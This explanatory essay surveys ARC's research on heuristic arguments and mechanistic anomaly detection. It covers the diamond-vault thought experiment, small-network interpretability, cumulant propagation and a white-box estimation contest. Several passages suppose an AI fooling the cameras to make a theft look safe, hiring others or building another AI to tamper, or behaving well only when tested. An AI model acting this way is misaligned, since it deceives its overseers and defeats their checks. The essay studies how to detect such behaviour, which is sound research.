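Matolcsi imagines a robber who builds a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, something that never happened in training. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place without having left the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any line between normal and abnormal reasons for the diamond appearing safe could put this battle on the normal side and camera tampering on the other. He expects false alarms over much smaller changes, such as a robber with a somewhat different drill. His former colleagues expect them only in stranger cases, but he notes that it is hard to disagree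 properly when nobody has the algorithm.

According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that tampering is fragile. If the AI carries out only half of its plan to defend the diamond, the robber may steal it, but then all the cameras show an empty vault. If the AI does only half of its tampering, one camera may show a diamond while another doesn't. So we could use the predictor to check what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions, and reject the plan if the sensor readings ever conflict.

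The idea works best in Xu's lever example. With only two of the first three levers pulled, there is no wall, the robber takes the diamond, and both sensors are off. With only the fourth lever pulled, one sensor is on and the other is off. The test also doesn't depend on whether a plan is new, so in principle the nanobots could pass.

Matolcsi calls this a clever idea and supports experiments along these lines, but it seems to him to have little to do with heuristic arguments, because if the AI wrote its plan in English, we could delete half the sentences and run the predictor again without any theory of explanation. A plan with 100 actions also has about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try them all, though he expects a smarter search could deal with this.

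The AI could also hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. If only half of a hiring plan is carried out, probably nobody gets hired, and the cameras then agree. Instead of deleting parts of the plan, ARC might delete parts of the explanation, such as the step where the hired people reach the second camera. But an honest defence also has an explanation, which relies on facts such as gravity staying constant, and Matolcsi has no idea what the predictor would show if that fact were deleted. ARC had argued earlier that cases involving outside agents aren't a reason to give up on an approach, since separate methods can often deal with them.

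His last answer seems the most damaging. Suppose the robber also tries to tamper with the cameras, and the AI defends the diamond and every camera. With half of its actions deleted, the AI protects only some of the cameras, the robber tampers with the rest, and the sensors give conflicting readings. The test then rejects an honest plan. The vault has to guard against robbers who cover their tracks, and by Matolcsi's account ARC acknowledged this weakness in the test but had no solution.

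## What the example assumed, and what work on neural networks found

The glider detector works in theory partly because Christiano gives the scientists a model that runs Life, a ready-made explanation, and starting cells that are random and independent. A trained network comes with none of these, and since 2022 ARC and others have been finding out how much their absence matters.

### Reading a very small network

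The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Such a network reads the numbers one at a time and updates a few internal values, its hidden neurons, after each:

new values = ReLU(W × old values + w × new number).

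W and w are weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, the network scores each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest of these networks has ten parameters and takes only two numbers as input, x₀ and x₁, so its task is to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 cases, and ARC can explain this from the weights alone. The difference between the network's two scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network switches its answer almost exactly where x₀ = x₁. The narrow region where it is wrong contains about 1 in 2π × 2,048 cases, which matches the observed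 error rate.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the surprising facts in its explanation total no more bits than the optimisation used to choose its weights. The explanation of the ten-parameter network contains about 40 bits of surprising facts, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the optimisation. ARC "more-or-less" understands the next network, which has 32 parameters and takes three numbers as input.

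The next network has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to check one by one, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions. It found some that track the largest number so far with one recent number left out. These are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC built a network by hand that works this way and is right 99% of the time. But its analysis of the trained network covers only 5 of the 16 hidden neurons, and it couldn't match most of the neurons to those in the handmade one. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still called it "surprisingly difficult" to estimate the loss of such models from their weights as accurately as sampling can.

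ARC knew exactly what this network was trained to do and knew a good way to do it, but still couldn't say how the network does it. The scientists in the glider example don't have this problem, because Christiano assumes that their model runs Life and not some other procedure with nearly the same output. They also need much less accuracy. An estimate of A-B patterns that is off by a factor of ten can still point them to the right events, whereas ARC now wants estimates that compete with sampling.

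### Who finds the explanation?

Christiano could write the glider explanation because players of Life had known about gliders for decades. For a trained network, somebody or something has to find the explanation, and Matolcsi argues that finding it is the hard part.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation is a string in some formal language, possibly as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm called an estimator, rather than a person, reads the explanation along with the network's weights and estimates the network's average output. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, with a suitable explanation, an estimator can always do at least as well as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing.

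The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC can't define formally but illustrates with an example. Suppose a crude argument gives an estimate of 0 for a function's average. The estimator then evaluates the function on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has found nothing in the function's structure that connects the inputs it tried to the others. An AI that behaves well only when it is being tested would also have a perfect record, which is a reason to accept this odd-looking answer. If the function always returns 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation to estimate the average as 1.

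As stated, the conjecture is trivial, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, c, and requires one explanation to produce good estimates on average over random choices of c. Even then, the conjecture is only that a good explanation exists. A more useful version, which ARC calls "train and explain", requires an algorithm that builds the explanation alongside training, in roughly the time that training takes. Making a model would then take about twice as much computation.

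The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to note each piece of a network's structure as training adds it. ARC's Michael Winer, speaking for himself, explained why in June 2026. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except how it behaves. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. Christiano's scientists also trained their model, but the glider explanation does not use any information about how the training went.

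Nobody at ARC yet knows how to write such structure down in general. Winer admits that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and says that good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be a "huge red flag". Winer also points out that Matolcsi's criticisms came out before most of the recent progress, but that progress has mostly been on networks with random weights, which have very little structure to find.

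### Cumulant propagation

ARC has a working method for those networks: cumulant propagation, the scheme Christiano trusted most in 2022. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops it for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function such as ReLU to every value. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over random Gaussian inputs without running the network.

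Cumulants are summary statistics. The first-order ones are means, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The method works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all the others are 0.
2. At each matrix of weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. This step adds no error of its own, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, and similar rules hold for the higher orders.
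3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a series of polynomials and use the first few terms to estimate the new cumulants.
4. Repeat to the last layer and read off the mean.

A small calculation with their formula shows why the covariances matter. Take two neurons whose inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.1. After ReLU, each has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, and their covariance is about

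0.1/4 + 0.08 × 0.1² = 0.026.

If the next layer adds the two, the variance of the sum is 0.34 + 0.34 + 2 × 0.026 = 0.73. Treating the neurons as independent would give 0.68. The average after the next ReLU depends on that variance, so ignoring a correlation in one layer causes an error in the mean one layer later.

This is the same kind of reasoning as the naive estimate for Life, with corrections added. It works here because each neuron in a wide random network mixes hundreds of others with random weights, so the typical correlation between two neurons is only about 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons in a layer, or 6% for a width of 256. This doesn't carry over to Life, where neighbouring cells are strongly correlated and stay neighbours at every step. A wide random network is more like Reia and Kinouchi's version of Life with random neighbours, where the mean-field estimate was correct.

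Life also applies one rule repeatedly, as a recurrent network does with its weights. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs because it thinks this repetition makes interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance. Wu and colleagues list the average behaviour of cellular automata, the family that includes Life, among the problems on which researchers could investigate ARC's broader conjecture. The success on MLPs therefore doesn't yet show that the method can handle Life, the world Christiano used to introduce the idea.

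### How well it works

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, their best algorithm needs n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers networks with polynomial functions in place of ReLU, but they also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

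ARC most wants an advantage over sampling for rare events, because a catastrophic action might never appear in any sample. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's value exceeds 3. With N samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability drops below 1/N. Using as much compute as 5,695 samples, cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that threshold, or about one in 570,000. This is the clearest evidence so far that researchers can use a heuristic argument to learn something about a network that they would miss by running it.

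Depth is a serious limit, and ARC made it the focus of a public contest with the company AIcrowd. Entrants could use any method to estimate the average values in the last layer of random networks, without exceeding a set amount of arithmetic. In its announcement, AIcrowd expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, which closed in October, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep so that cumulant methods would be more competitive.

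One entrant, Henry (2026), ran ARC's own code, tracking only means and covariances, in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*. The squared error was 39 times that of a sampling method with the full Phase 1 budget. The approximation at each layer was good. A single step from the true means and covariances going into the last layer had slightly less error than sampling, but feeding each layer's estimate into the next made the error 52 times larger. Correcting the means at every layer removed nearly all of this increase. Correcting only the covariances made the result worse, because their errors had been partly cancelling the errors in the means.

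The same thing happens on a small scale in Christiano's density estimate, which is exact for one step but very inaccurate after four. This suggests that checking each step of an explanation separately isn't enough to show that the whole explanation is good.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), by the same entrant, describes leading entries that refined random sampling by spacing their inputs very evenly and skipping neurons that never fire. One team also used a cumulant-style estimate of the first nine layers to correct its samples, which reduced its error by about 18%. That team's purely analytic method greatly improved on ARC's, but had about eight times the error of the best sampling designs.

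ARC had also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a small (logarithmic) factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reported that this holds in several cases but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. The original, weaker conjecture that mechanistic estimators can match sampling is unaffected.

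### Gliders inside a trained network

All these networks are untrained, which is a more serious limit. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is much harder, would be to account for the effect of each training step. In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and a method that drops everything above the third or fourth order will miss them.

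A glider consists of five live cells and the dead cells around them, and it hardly shows up in the statistics of any two cells. Tracking every group of five isn't possible, since four million cells contain about 10³¹ such groups, so a method needs to be given the groups that matter. ARC hopes that "advice" recorded during training will provide this information for networks, but it doesn't have a general way to produce the advice.

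### Telling normal from abnormal

Even a perfect explanation of the training data wouldn't by itself determine which new cases count as normal. The most direct experiments on this use "quirky" language models, which are trained to answer correctly in one context and make systematic mistakes in another. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained detectors on the models' internal activity in normal cases and tested whether they flagged the other cases. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

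This is only indirect evidence about ARC's plan, because the detectors look for unusual activity and don't use an explanation of the model's behaviour. The experiment was also easier than the real problem in one way, because the researchers had built the difference between normal and abnormal into the models. That left no disputed cases like nanobots or glider guns.

ARC has meanwhile given the question less priority. In Winer's outline of the research agenda, the main plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low, with anomaly detection as an optional extra. Winer writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture". Winer can't begin to say how it would work, though many colleagues are still optimistic.

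The main plan may not work without it. To estimate how often catastrophes happen, ARC needs a definition of a catastrophe that a clever model can't get around. If the definition depends on what the cameras show, a model could get around it by fooling the cameras, as in the example of the vault with the fake diamond. Winer acknowledges that anomaly detection might help here, and says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

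In August, Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he was back as executive director. His stated aim for the next six months is to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do and use them "to detect and address misalignment". That aim could cover either approach.

### Toy worlds that can fail

This record gives some support to Christiano's way of working. The glider example raised the problem of measuring how much of a single case an explanation captures, and four years later ARC still has no precise statement of what such a measure should do. Finding this problem with two sensors and a glider took much less work than finding it with a large model would have.

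But the example also made the difficult parts look like details. Christiano supplied everything except the reasoning at the end, so only that reasoning could have gone wrong. ARC has so far been unable to fully explain a network with 432 parameters, yet a reader of the example could easily think that the main difficulty is how to define a glider.

The second-largest-number networks and the contest are toy problems too, and in some ways they are further from a real AI system than the glider story, since they contain nothing like a diamond or a robber. But anyone can check whether the proposed method does better than running the network on random inputs, and at 32 layers it did not. ARC could test the glider problem in a similar way by estimating from the rules how often A-B patterns appear on a real board, then counting them in a simulation.
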